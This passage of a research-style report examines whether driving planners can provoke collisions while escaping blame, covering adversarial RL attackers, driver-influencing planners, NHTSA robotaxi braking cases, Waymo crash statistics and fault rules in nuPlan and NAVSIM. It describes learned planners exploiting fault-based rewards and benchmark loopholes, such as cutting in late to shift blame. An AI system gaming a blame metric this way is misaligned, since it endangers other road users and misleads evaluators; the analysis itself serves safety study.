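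The victim was also a learned policy, with a short-range safety check that could override its choice of action. Zhang and colleagues ran it for a million episodes at each of three traffic densities, first without the attacker and then with it. The victim never caused a crash without trying to avoid it until the attacker was added, when it caused 1,794 such crashes in three million episodes. Episodes lasted at most 200 seconds, so this is at least one crash per 93 hours of driving.

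The experiment supports Koopman's suggestion that machine learning could become good at avoiding blame. The attacker learned from the reward how to put the other car at fault, without being programmed with a method for doing so.

The attacker is less clearly blameless under the full RSS model. In 1,060 of the crashes, the victim and another car, nearly always the attacker, were moving into the middle lane from opposite sides. Zhang and colleagues describe responsibility in that situation as shared, but follow Chinese traffic law in assigning most of it to the car coming from the left. RSS requires both cars to stop moving towards each other, so the other car could be formally responsible too. Excluding these crashes leaves 734 in which the victim alone was at fault by the study's rules.

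Even those rules favor the attacker, because fault depends only on the last one-second step before impact. If both cars are in their lanes at that point, the rear one is responsible. An attacker could cut in recklessly, finish changing lanes just in time, and escape blame. Under RSS, the attacker could still be responsible, because fault depends on the situation when the danger began. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they left out this part of RSS.

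The victim collided with the attacker itself in 94 per cent of the 1,794 crashes. The study is therefore better evidence that a planner can learn to be hit, including while it changes lanes, than that it can learn to make others collide while it drives away.

*A Benchmark for Security Evaluation of Adversarial Manoeuvre Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Emamy, Maugeri and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source platform for training attackers and testing victims in the MetaDrive simulator. The attacker can only drive, and cannot inspect the victim's software or tamper with its sensors. In preliminary highway experiments, a trained attacker raised victims' mission failure rate by 10 percentage points. A failed mission need not involve a crash, so this figure is a better measure of disruption than of injury.

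### The missing experiment

A brief search found no published test that constrains an adversarial planner with an RSS filter and counts the crashes around it. Researchers have mostly used RSS to assess vehicles in simulations rather than to restrain the attacker. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* uses RSS to classify each response of the vehicle under test as proper or improper. *ScenePilot* combines RSS distances and the room left to steer away into a safety score, which it uses to generate difficult traffic scenes.

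The missing test would not be hard to design. A planner would earn reward for other road users' crashes, and a filter would block any command that broke an RSS rule, with a stated value for B. The vehicles behind it would keep gaps recorded on real roads and react as slowly as real drivers do. Researchers could then compare the planner with one that stops just as often but at random moments.

The worked example of the needless stop already proves that provoked collisions are possible under RSS, but such a test could measure the size of the problem. It would show how much better a search does than random braking at provoking collisions under RSS, and how many of the crashes come from sudden stops that a limit on needless braking would prevent. It would also show whether the duty of extra evasive effort prevents any of these collisions in practice, which depends on how engineers implement it.

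### Planners that change what drivers do

Experiments with people driving the other car have studied how an automated car can influence them, rather than attacks. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argued that automated cars are timid because they treat other drivers as moving obstacles to avoid. Their planner predicts how a driver will respond to each action it might take, then picks the action with the best predicted outcome. It assumes that the driver is pursuing a goal of their own, which the team estimated from recordings of one person driving in a simulator.

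They then gave the planner additional goals for influencing the human driver. In one scenario it had to slow the driver down, in another to move him to the left or right, and in a third to get him to go first at a junction. Ten licensed drivers used a steering wheel and pedals in a simple two-dimensional simulator. Compared with runs in which the planner had no such goal, the drivers went more slowly, moved in the intended direction and went first at the junction more often. All of these effects were statistically significant.

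To slow a driver, Sadigh and colleagues' planner merged in front of him. It blocked two lanes so that he took the third, and it backed up slightly at the junction to get him to go first. The researchers hadn't programmed these tactics. This is relevant to misdirected planners because it shows that a goal and a rough model of human reactions can be enough to produce the manoeuvres. The model didn't need to be very accurate, since the participants' behaviour only partly matched its predictions.

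The experiment did not test whether those tactics would work against a safety envelope, because the planner penalized collisions but had no RSS filter. Such a filter might have blocked merges that left too little room. Sadigh and colleagues wanted cars that could negotiate with people instead of always giving way, and were not trying to cause crashes.

### Finding out who is distracted

A planner that waits for a dangerous moment would benefit from detecting whether the driver behind is paying attention. In a further experiment, Sadigh's group tested whether a planner could do this by provoking small reactions. The car edged towards the driver's lane, braked slightly in front of the driver or crept forward at a junction, and then monitored the response. An attentive driver tends to slow down or leave more room, while a distracted one may carry on as before.

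Eight drivers aged 21 to 26 took part, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The planner's average estimate of the probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. It distinguished the two better when it probed drivers than when it only watched them.

The driver behind has some protection if a planner can only guess whether they are distracted. A few gentle taps on the brakes, all permitted by the basic RSS rules, could weaken that protection by giving the planner some information about the driver's attention. In the experiment, the planner still had to avoid collisions, so it braked less in front of distracted drivers than in front of attentive ones. A planner designed to provoke collisions could use the same estimate to choose when to brake hard. The evidence comes from only eight young people who knew they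 were in a study, and distraction from a phone game may be easier to detect than a wandering mind.

The group reported that in its experiments, the planner's usual goal of balancing safety and progress sometimes brought the automated car dangerously close to the human's car and even led to crashes. The crashes were unintended, and the researchers did not work out who was responsible for them.

### Whether people learn to resist

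Drivers may stop responding to a trick once they have seen it a few times. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested this with an automated car meant to slow people down on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Its planner had a penalty for collisions and, like the 2016 planner, was based on the assumption that people would always react the same way.

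Forty-five people watched the start of each encounter online and chose whether to yield or pass, and ten others drove in a simulator. Each participant had 36 encounters with the car, 12 in each setting. The car influenced people at first, but by the end the simulator drivers got further along the road. The online participants also passed the car more often by the end, except at the roundabout, where few of them had yielded to begin with.

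This supports the hope that road users would adapt to a vehicle that often stops for no reason. But the conditions were unusually favourable to adaptation, because the participants met the same car repeatedly in one session and knew which car it was. On a real road, a driver might meet a particular make of vehicle only occasionally, among hundreds of others.

Drivers may also fail to adapt to a planner that accounts for their adaptation. Sagheb and colleagues built one that keeps updating its estimate of how the driver's responses are changing. Twenty drivers, mostly men in their twenties, each had 180 encounters on a simulated highway and at an intersection, 60 with this planner and 60 with each of two simpler ones. The adaptive planner kept slowing people down after the others had lost much of their effect. Participants also found it harder to predict.

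Unpredictability seems to help a machine avoid giving way to people. In one test, 11 people repeatedly crossed a room in the path of a small drone. A drone that varied between bold and cautious behaviour had to back away less than one that always yielded at the same distance. On a road, such erratic behaviour would itself be dangerous.

People might change how they follow automated vehicles even if nobody tries to influence them. Sagheb and colleagues write that as these vehicles become more common, people form new expectations of how closely they can follow them and leave more responsibility for avoiding accidents to the automated car. If that makes people follow more closely, a needless stop becomes more dangerous. The driving experiments in this section do not measure this effect, because the researchers assigned the situations and looked mainly at yielding, speed and position.

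### Influence and induced crashes

The driver experiments show that a planner can change what people do, often without much knowledge of them, but causing a driver to slow down is very different from causing a crash. Most drivers who brake for a car merging ahead of them avoid a collision, so a planner that uses this reaction depends on their competence. To provoke a crash, it would need situations in which people react too late or choose badly, and a model of normal driving may predict those poorly. Sadigh's group expected its model of human reactions to work badly in adversarial situations, because the model assumes that people correctly anticipate what the car is about to do.

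Sagheb and colleagues recorded collisions, and the number varied with the type of planner. The adaptive planner had fewer than either of the others at the intersection, and about as many on the highway as a planner that varied its driving randomly. Stronger influence therefore didn't simply mean more crashes. However, all three planners had a penalty for colliding, and the drivers risked only points in a game, so these numbers cannot be used to estimate how many crashes a planner without that penalty would cause on a road.

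## Robotaxis struck from behind

Robotaxis on public roads have braked unnecessarily, and people following them have crashed and been injured. Public records document these cases and a federal regulator's response, but do not show that any of the vehicles used RSS. Software faults or ordinary caution caused the braking, rather than a wrong goal, so these crashes do not show how often a planner could provoke collisions if it gained from them.

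The regulator is NHTSA, whose Office of Defects Investigation publishes a short résumé when it opens or closes a case. The office has investigated two robotaxi companies over hard braking: Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, and Zoox, which Amazon owns.

### Cruise

The Cruise case began on 12 December 2022 over three crashes, which NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) describes. Each time, a Cruise vehicle braked hard because another road user was approaching fast from behind, and that road user then hit the back of it. Two people were hurt. All three Cruise vehicles had a human supervisor on board.

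NHTSA was also concerned about Cruise vehicles that stopped in traffic lanes or junctions and stayed there. Other drivers might swerve into oncoming traffic or a bicycle lane to get round them, and could crash without touching the Cruise vehicle. The agency found no crashes or injuries among the stoppages it reviewed.

NHTSA counted 7,632 hard-braking events and determined that Cruise vehicles had "contributed to" ten crashes, according to the *ODI Resume* (2024) that closed the case on 20 August 2024. Four of those crashes injured a vulnerable road user, a term that includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

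That is about one crash for every 760 hard-braking events, but this ratio is not the chance that a following vehicle will hit a car that brakes suddenly. NHTSA selected the events by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate, so some were probably good responses to something ahead. It also did not publish how often another vehicle was close behind, and without one, hard braking can't lead to a rear-end crash.

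Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) gives three causes for the unexpected braking:

- The software wrongly predicted where a close follower was about to go.
- The sensors became less precise because the follower was so near.
- The software reacted to a supposed danger ahead that had nothing to do with the follower.

With the first two causes, a vehicle following closely triggers the braking, so the automated vehicle brakes when braking is most dangerous. The hypothetical planner that taps its brakes to shake off tailgaters also brakes at the most dangerous time, because its penalty was badly chosen. At Cruise, errors in prediction and sensing were enough to cause such braking.

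The recall covered all 1,194 vehicles in Cruise's American fleet and software going back to June 2021. It had little effect on the road because Cruise had already replaced the software. Cruise had no customers to notify because it or General Motors owned every vehicle. Cruise filed the recall after NHTSA asked for one in July 2024 as a way to close the case. Cruise identified eight collisions that might be related, while NHTSA had identified ten, and wrote that it "does not agree with NHTSA's conclusion". According to Insurance Journal, the two disagreed over whether a recall was needed.

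Cruise mainly argued that its vehicles braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. It submitted supporting data to NHTSA, but the recall report contains no figures. Even if the claim is right, how dangerous the braking was also depends on how often somebody was close behind.

### Zoox

On 24 and 28 April 2024, two motorcyclists ran into the back of Zoox test vehicles, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 10 May. According to the agency's *ODI Resume* (2024), both crashes happened in daylight and caused minor injuries. Both vehicles were Toyota Highlanders fitted with Zoox's system and were driving themselves, with a safety driver aboard.

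Zoox later described the two crashes to the agency. In Las Vegas, a motorcyclist accelerated, apparently to overtake, while the Zoox vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it. Shepardson and Sophia reported for Reuters that the underlying fault was an overcautious reaction to a cyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk just after the traffic light turned green. A rider waiting behind a car has good reason to expect it to pull away when the light turns green.

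In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind a Zoox vehicle and crossed from its left side to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle.

Braking helps a car avoid a danger ahead, but it shortens the gap to anything approaching from behind. Suppose a rider is 15 metres behind the car and closing at 5 m/s. He will reach it in three seconds, which is enough time to steer past. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² and he holds his speed, he will reach it in less than 1.8 seconds.

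In a letter to Zoox, *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024), NHTSA pointed out that in both crashes the vehicle had braked for a road user whose front edge was not ahead of its own. The agency called the risk "particularly acute" for people behind, who could not reasonably anticipate such braking. It also asked Zoox to count every time its software had braked harder than 0.4 g, or about 3.9 m/s², a threshold that the gentler stop in the worked example, at 4 m/s², slightly exceeds.

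NHTSA closed the case on 31 March 2025. According to its *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency had determined that Zoox vehicles contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. Federal rules did not require one of the four to be reported, so the agency would not have found it from the mandatory crash reports alone.

Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025), the letter acknowledging the recall, gives a motorcyclist rapidly approaching from behind and a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk as examples of what could trigger the fault. Like Cruise, Zoox fixed the software before filing the recall. It had updated its whole fleet by 7 November 2024, and it reported no repeat of either problem after 28 April. Its preliminary view was that neither problem was a defect or an unreasonable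 risk, since the situations were unlikely and the consequences mild. It filed the recall anyway, partly "in light of NHTSA's position".

NHTSA found that the vehicles had helped cause the crashes, but it did not say in either closing résumé who was at fault. It obtained a recall from both companies even though other people had run into their vehicles.

### Needless braking that nobody hit

On 29 June 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation of more than four years into "phantom braking" by Tesla cars without requiring a recall or any other action from the company. Drivers using cruise control or Tesla's other driver-assistance features had reported that their cars slowed suddenly with nothing ahead, typically by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2026). After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents.

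NHTSA identified no collisions. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, the cars did not stop, and the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a crash. The agency closed the case, citing the low demonstrated hazard, but said that this was not a finding that no defect existed.

Whether crashes had occurred seems to have mattered more than whether the braking was needed. That is a sensible way to prioritize thousands of complaints, but it means that action against a vehicle that brakes at bad moments may have to wait until people have run into it. The Tesla drivers could also correct the car themselves by pressing the accelerator, but a driverless robotaxi has nobody to do that.

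### How often it happens

In the early years of testing, other drivers ran into the back of automated vehicles remarkably often. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) uses crash reports that companies had to file in California between 2014 and early 2020, along with a study that recorded more than 3,500 people driving their own cars. The cameras and sensors in that study caught even small bumps that nobody would report to the police, so Goodall could compare minor crashes in both groups.

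After adjusting for age, Goodall found that automated vehicles were struck from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 for human drivers. Some of the gap came from where the vehicles drove. The human rate was 7.6 in business and industrial districts. Waymo, which tested mostly around suburban Mountain View, had a rate of 10.4, and the margins of error for these two rates overlap. Cruise had a rate of 43.6 in downtown San Francisco. The human rate in urban areas was 6.6, but that figure is based on about five crashes, and Goodall could not rule out that San Francisco's density explained Cruise's rate.

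Goodall also separated vehicles that had stopped from those still moving. Moving automated vehicles had 8.4 crashes per million miles, not far above the 6.5 for human drivers in business districts. When stopped, automated vehicles had 8.9 and human drivers 1.8. Goodall inferred that if the automated vehicles' behaviour contributed, it was more likely because of when and where they stopped than how sharply they slowed down. A car that brakes hard may already have stopped when the following car hits it, which weakens this inference. The ego vehicle in the worked example of the needless stop, for instance, would count as stopped.

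*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared driverless Waymo vehicles with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024. Over about 50 million miles, there were 13 two-vehicle crashes in which another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind and two in which the Waymo hit the other vehicle.

| Two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
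|---|---|---|---|
| Hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | −40% |
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | −91% |

With only 13 crashes, the 40 per cent reduction is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 65 per cent lower than human drivers to 3 per cent higher, so Waymo may be no better than people at avoiding being hit. Its advantage in not hitting others is much clearer. (These rates are far below Goodall's mainly because Teoh and colleagues left out crashes too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police.)

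The researchers judged the automated vehicle to be the primary contributor, or possibly so, in seven of the study's 53 front-to-rear crashes across all companies. It was the striking vehicle in only three, so in at least four crashes it may have been the primary contributor even though the other vehicle struck it.

### Waymo's results by crash type

Waymo publishes its own figures, which ran to 220.6 million driverless miles by March 2026. It estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, using crash categories from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). For crashes in which anyone was reported injured, the main results are:

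| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 340 | 13 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 139 | 73 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 81 | 6 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 60 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 57 | 11 | −81% |
| Cyclist | 56 | 9 | −84% |
| Motorcyclist | 38 | 6 | −84% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected for human drivers. Waymo's table does not show how often its vehicle was the one in front, but this can be roughly estimated. Every two-vehicle front-to-rear crash has one vehicle in each position, so human drivers would have been in front in about 70 of the 139 front-to-rear injury crashes expected for them. If Waymo's vehicles were in front as often as in the insurance institute's study (13 of 15 cases), they were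 in front in about 63 of Waymo's 73.

On this estimate, people cause injuries by running into a Waymo almost as often as by running into a human-driven car. Nearly all of the improvement in this category comes from Waymo hitting fewer vehicles. The estimate ignores pile-ups and assumes that injury crashes divide the same way as other crashes, so it would not be surprising if the true reduction in injuries from people running into Waymos were a quarter, or zero.

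Even when a vehicle hits others far less often, the crashes where others hit it may not fall by a similar amount. The drivers behind a Waymo are the same people who follow everyone else, and a careful vehicle has limited influence over them, so these crashes do not imply that Waymo brakes badly.

### Problems with the comparison

Until June 2025, robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact to NHTSA, while police records of human drivers' crashes leave out many minor ones. Waymo cites a federal estimate that about 60 per cent of human crashes with only property damage, and 32 per cent of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. It corrects for this by raising the human injury rate. Teoh and colleagues instead read the companies' accounts and excluded the 78 per cent of crashes for which they judged that a reasonable person would not have called the police. That judgement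 is subjective, and the accounts often lack detail. The choice of method matters a good deal for rear-end crashes, because many are slow bumps that two human drivers might settle between themselves.

Distance driven is also a poor measure of exposure. Robotaxis work in busy streets and stop often for passengers, so other people have more chances per mile to run into them. Waymo adjusts its crash figures for human drivers to match the parts of each city where it drives most. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with human drivers across whole urban areas, so their San Francisco figures for human drivers include Oakland. Neither could adjust for time of day. A better comparison would count crashes per stop, or per hour with a vehicle close behind, but nobody publishes those figures for both robotaxis and human drivers. Zoox and the other operators do not publish full mileage, so there is no equivalent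 per-mile rate for them.

About half of the Waymos in the insurance institute's sample of driverless crashes were empty. Empty vehicles lower the number of injury crashes, particularly those in which another vehicle hits the robotaxi, because there is nobody inside to hurt. This is a real benefit, but it does not show that the robotaxi is better at avoiding being hit.

The figures leave out two kinds of crash that matter most here. To match the police data, Teoh and colleagues count a motorcyclist running into the back of a robotaxi as a motorcycle crash, so their rate for being hit from behind excludes the kind of crash that started the Zoox investigation. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle. This is fair because police databases don't list human drivers who influenced a crash without being in it, but it means such a crash cannot affect Waymo's published comparison,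 even if the company has reported it to NHTSA.

### Crashes behind and around a Waymo

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews reports of 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Half of those Waymos were waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, and only 13 were moving in ordinary traffic. Six were giving way to somebody, and four had stopped for a passenger.

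Most of these stops were ones any driver would make. The review found two possible exceptions. One Waymo stopped because it had detected a "potential nearby emergency vehicle", which may not have existed. Another started to move, then stopped again and turned on its hazard lights, and Waymo did not explain why.

One of the 48 was fatal. At about 1:20 a.m. on 14 September 2025, an empty Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, was slowing to turn right into a parking lot. According to the crash report filed with NHTSA, its turn signal was on and it was giving way to a pedestrian crossing the entrance. A motorcycle hit its rear left corner from behind, and the rider fell into the road. A car passing on the left then struck him. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo involved in deadly Tempe crash, PD says* reported that the motorcyclist died. Tempe Police's *Timeline Shows 19-Year-Old at Tempe Tavern Before Fatal Hit-and-Run*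 (2025) gives his age as 18 and says that the driver of the second car left the scene. Police later found her.

None of these accounts attributes fault to the Waymo, and by the company's description it slowed for a good reason, so a ban on needless braking would have made no difference. But the case shows that the force of the first impact may be a poor guide to the harm that follows, which here depended on a car in the next lane.

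In two of the 78 crashes, nothing hit the Waymo. In one, a smaller version of the pile-up, a vehicle ran into the back of the vehicle two places behind a Waymo. The other happened on a rainy Saturday in October 2025 near the Golden Gate Bridge. A routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not equipped to drive on, and it stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder.

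Four vehicles got around the stopped Waymo safely. After 2 minutes and 18 seconds, the driver of a Honda SUV tried to pass it too and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital. Understanding AI counts the stop as a mistake of excessive caution by Waymo. The Waymo's stopping in a bad place was enough to lead to the crash, but Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes like this one, in which nothing hits its vehicle.

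Shared software can cause many robotaxis to stop this way at once. In early April 2026, robotaxis of the Chinese service Apollo Go suddenly shut down across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Crash rates from ordinary days would have been of little use in predicting this, because on those days vehicles stop one at a time.

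## At-fault crash counts as a safety measure

If robotaxi companies counted only crashes in which their vehicles were at fault, their records would omit most crashes in which people ran into a robotaxi. Some industry supporters want them to count this way. Researchers who build planners already use a version of this measure to score planners in simulation and to train them.

If a company uses the same at-fault filter to train a planner and to evaluate it, the evaluation can't catch the harm that training ignored. Suppose that over some distance human drivers have 100 injury crashes and are at fault in 50 of them. Over the same distance, planner A is at fault in 10 crashes, and other people run into it in 40. Planner B is never at fault, but it brakes so erratically that people run into it 200 times. An at-fault count ranks B first. Training that penalises only at-fault crashes does not discourage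 braking like B's, and a company that measures the result with the same count records zero crashes. In the earlier sum, training and measurement both cover only E, while all of B's harm is in O.

### Koopman's objection

Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for almost 30 years, asks readers to imagine a robotaxi much like planner B. It brakes unexpectedly, or harder than people do, so drivers used to human habits keep hitting it from behind. It has twice the crash rate of human drivers but no at-fault crashes. Its passengers are also twice as likely to be hurt, so he does not accept that it is safer than human drivers.

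He also doubts that companies would count honestly. A robotaxi company holds most of the data about a crash and has a strong incentive to blame somebody else. In one case, two robotaxis hit the same towed vehicle during a single tow, and the company said the tow truck had it "improperly" positioned. The company later fixed the fault in its robotaxis through a recall. In another case, a robotaxi turned across the path of a speeding car, and one person in each vehicle was hurt. The company called the other driver "at most fault" and did not count the crash against itself.

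Courts can correct a company's account of who was responsible for a crash, but cases take years, settlements typically include no admission of fault, and a pedestrian with moderate injuries may have no way to pay for a lawyer. A formal definition of responsibility, such as the one in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), would solve part of this problem, because anyone with accurate data could use it to check the company's account.

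Koopman also worries about how at-fault counts will affect what companies work on. These counts give a vehicle no credit for avoiding a crash that someone else was about to cause, so a company struggling to catch up with its rivals has little reason to develop that skill. Its learned software may also become good at avoiding blame.

He proposes publishing an at-fault rate alongside a rate of harm per mile that ignores blame. If only the at-fault rate is low, the robotaxis may have shifted blame to human drivers without making the roads safer. Planner B would stand out because it has 0 at-fault crashes but 200 in total, while planner A has 10 and 50. He thinks the at-fault rate first needs an objective, independently reviewed method of assigning fault and a way to handle pending cases and settlements. If only one figure could be published, he would choose deaths per mile.

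### Dividing deaths among vehicles

A death rate that ignores fault needs a rule for crashes that involve several vehicles. Koopman divides each death equally among the vehicles in the crash, so if one person dies in a three-vehicle crash, each vehicle is assigned a third of a death. Assigning a whole death to each vehicle would count that death three times in the total across all fleets. With equal shares, the total matches the number of people who died, and dividing it by total miles gives the usual national rate.

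When he wrote, Waymo had driven about 100 million driverless miles and been in two fatal crashes:

- A crash between three vehicles, one of them a motorcycle (apparently the one in Tempe), adds 1/3, or 0.33.
- A crash between seven cars adds 1/7, or 0.14.

The total is 0.47 deaths. He compares this with 0.63 to 0.7 for human drivers and calls the two roughly comparable, though there is far too little data to be confident.

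That comparison is probably too harsh on Waymo. If human drivers average one fatal crash per 100 million miles, 0.63 is the probability of at least one in that distance. The 0.47 should instead be compared with the expected number of deaths, which is higher. A reader's comment under the article gives the American rate as 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's share, 0.47, is a little over a third of that, though two crashes are too few to establish much.

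The method also gives odd results for provoked collisions because it divides each death equally among the vehicles that collide. If an automated vehicle's needless stop leads to a two-car crash that kills one person, the method assigns it half a death. If one person dies in a seven-car pile-up instead, the method assigns it a seventh, although more people were in danger. If the automated vehicle isn't hit, the method assigns it nothing. The death still counts in the figures for all traffic, so a large fleet that provoked many crashes could raise a city's overall death rate while its own rate stayed low.

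### What an at-fault rate is good for

A crash rate that ignores fault also has problems. It includes crashes in which another vehicle hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light, which better planning could seldom have prevented. A fleet will look worse in a city with many drunk or distracted drivers than it would elsewhere, and its maker cannot fix that by changing the software.

An at-fault rate isolates the crashes that the maker controls. Suppose a software update cuts a planner's at-fault crashes from 10 to 5 and leaves its 40 other crashes unchanged. The total falls only from 50 to 45, a difference that chance could easily produce, so engineers who looked only at the total might discard a good update.

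Total harm also does not measure negligence, since a fleet might reduce overall deaths and still occasionally drive through red lights. Koopman agrees that a high rate of negligent crashes would be unacceptable even if total harm fell. He also reports the argument that there might be far fewer crashes if every car were a robotaxi that is never at fault, which fits the RSS theorem about universal compliance. But people will share the road with robotaxis for many years, and the robotaxis' at-fault rate does not measure how safely the two interact.

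### Insurance claims

Insurers already collect statistics that depend on fault. Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, has compared liability claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. The first study, which Waymo (2023) announced, covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. It found no injury claims and significantly fewer property damage claims.

Waymo (2024) published an update in December 2024 that covered 25.3 million miles and added Los Angeles and Austin. The human baseline came from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving. Human Progress quotes the counts from Waymo's announcement:

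| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | −88% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | −92% |

Waymo also did better than recent cars with driver-assistance systems. Both injury claims were still open, and one more would have lowered the 92 per cent reduction to 88, but chance could not plausibly explain two claims instead of 26. This appears to be the latest study of its kind, and it covers about a ninth of the distance Waymo had driven by March 2026.

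Liability claims partly answer the complaint that companies judge themselves, since outsiders decide whether to file them. But they are much less useful for revealing provoked crashes. When a driver rear-ends a Waymo, his own insurer normally pays for the damage, and no claim is added against Waymo, however strange the stop was. He or his passengers could file one if they believed the stop was needless, and some probably would. If the Waymo provokes a crash without touching another vehicle, the injured people may not know it was involved.

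Combining the claims with a measure that ignores fault gives a rough version of Koopman's pair. Teoh and colleagues found that driverless Waymos were in 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, whoever was at fault. Suppose that human drivers are at fault in half of their crashes, and that Waymo has cut at-fault crashes by 90 per cent, as the claims suggest. If people ran into Waymos as often as they run into each other, total crashes would have fallen by only 45 per cent. They fell by 68 per cent, so crashes that were other people's fault must also have fallen, by about 46 per cent.

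The two sources cover different years, places and kinds of crash, so the 46 per cent is only a rough guide. The direction of the result is more certain, because it would reverse only if human drivers were at fault in more than about three-quarters of their crashes. On these figures, Waymo has not simply replaced at-fault crashes with provoked ones. In its public safety figures, Waymo counts crashes "regardless of who was at fault".

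### How planner benchmarks assign fault

Researchers developing planners usually have no fleet or claims data, so they compare planners on public benchmarks. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, which uses 1,282 hours of human driving recorded in four cities. A planner takes over the recorded car in simulation and receives a score for each scenario. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a related benchmark of the same name, which uses part of the same recordings. The planner receives real sensor data and produces a single four-second plan, which the benchmark then simulates.

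In both, an at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist reduces the score for that scenario to zero. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, give NAVSIM's exact rule, which differs slightly from nuPlan's:

| | nuPlan | NAVSIM |
|---|---|---|
| At fault | The ego vehicle hits something stopped, something ahead, or a vehicle in the next lane while changing lanes | The ego vehicle hits something stationary, hits anything with its front, or has a side collision at an intersection or while in more than one lane |
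| Excused | Another road user hits the ego vehicle from behind, or hits it while it is stopped | All other collisions, including most hits from behind |

These rules let a vehicle cut in recklessly and escape blame once it has settled into the new lane. The rules in Zhang and colleagues' experiment do the same, but RSS does not.

NAVSIM's original score for a scene is

NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

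where NC is the at-fault collision test and DAC tests whether the vehicle stayed on the drivable area. EP is progress along the route as a share of a safe maximum, TTC tests whether the vehicle kept clear of imminent collisions, and C tests comfort.

In the needless stop, the ego vehicle brakes from 20 m/s at 8 m/s² with a follower 30 metres behind. It covers 25 metres in four seconds instead of 80. If 80 metres is the safe maximum, EP is 0.31. Such a hard stop presumably fails the comfort test, so C is 0. TTC is 1 because that test excludes vehicles behind. The score is therefore about 0.55, whether the follower stops in time or hits the stationary ego vehicle at 39 km/h.

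The score's progress and comfort terms discourage needless stops. But the score does not favour planners that check what is behind them before braking. When a planner has to slow down anyway, braking late and hard improves its progress, and only the smaller comfort term favours braking early.

Results from the benchmark suggest that planners can score well without seeing behind the vehicle. On a scale of 0 to 100, *NAVSIM* reports 83.8 for a planner that used only forward-facing camera images. Two planners with cameras on all sides scored 83.4 and 84.0. The paper tentatively attributes the similar scores to the at-fault rule, which it acknowledges gives "little importance" to the scene behind the vehicle.

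### Traffic that does not react

The benchmarks excuse rear-end collisions for a good reason. In log replay, the simplest kind of simulation, every other road user repeats its recorded movements regardless of what the ego vehicle does. If the planner drives a little slower than the human did, the car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits the ego vehicle. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced the benchmark, describes such vehicles as "naively colliding" with the ego vehicle. Counting these collisions against the planner would penalize it for almost any driving slower than the original.

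In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by running four planners through the same scenes twice, once in log replay and once with cars that brake when the ego vehicle blocks them. Across 656 pairs of runs, collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 195 in log replay to 9 with the braking cars. Almost all of the 195 were rear-end collisions. At-fault collisions rose from 113 to 139, which could be due to chance.

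Log replay cannot show whether an automated vehicle provokes crashes, because provocation means changing what other road users do, and replayed road users always repeat their recorded movements. A replayed car behind the automated vehicle never brakes in response to it, so a collision between them does not show whether a real driver would have stopped in time. Replay also cannot reproduce crashes that the automated vehicle causes between other cars without touching them, because replayed cars that missed each other in the recording miss each other in every replay.

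### Traffic that reacts too well

Both benchmarks can also simulate cars that respond, using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to whatever is ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording. Karnchanachari and colleagues chose not to model them because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to predict.

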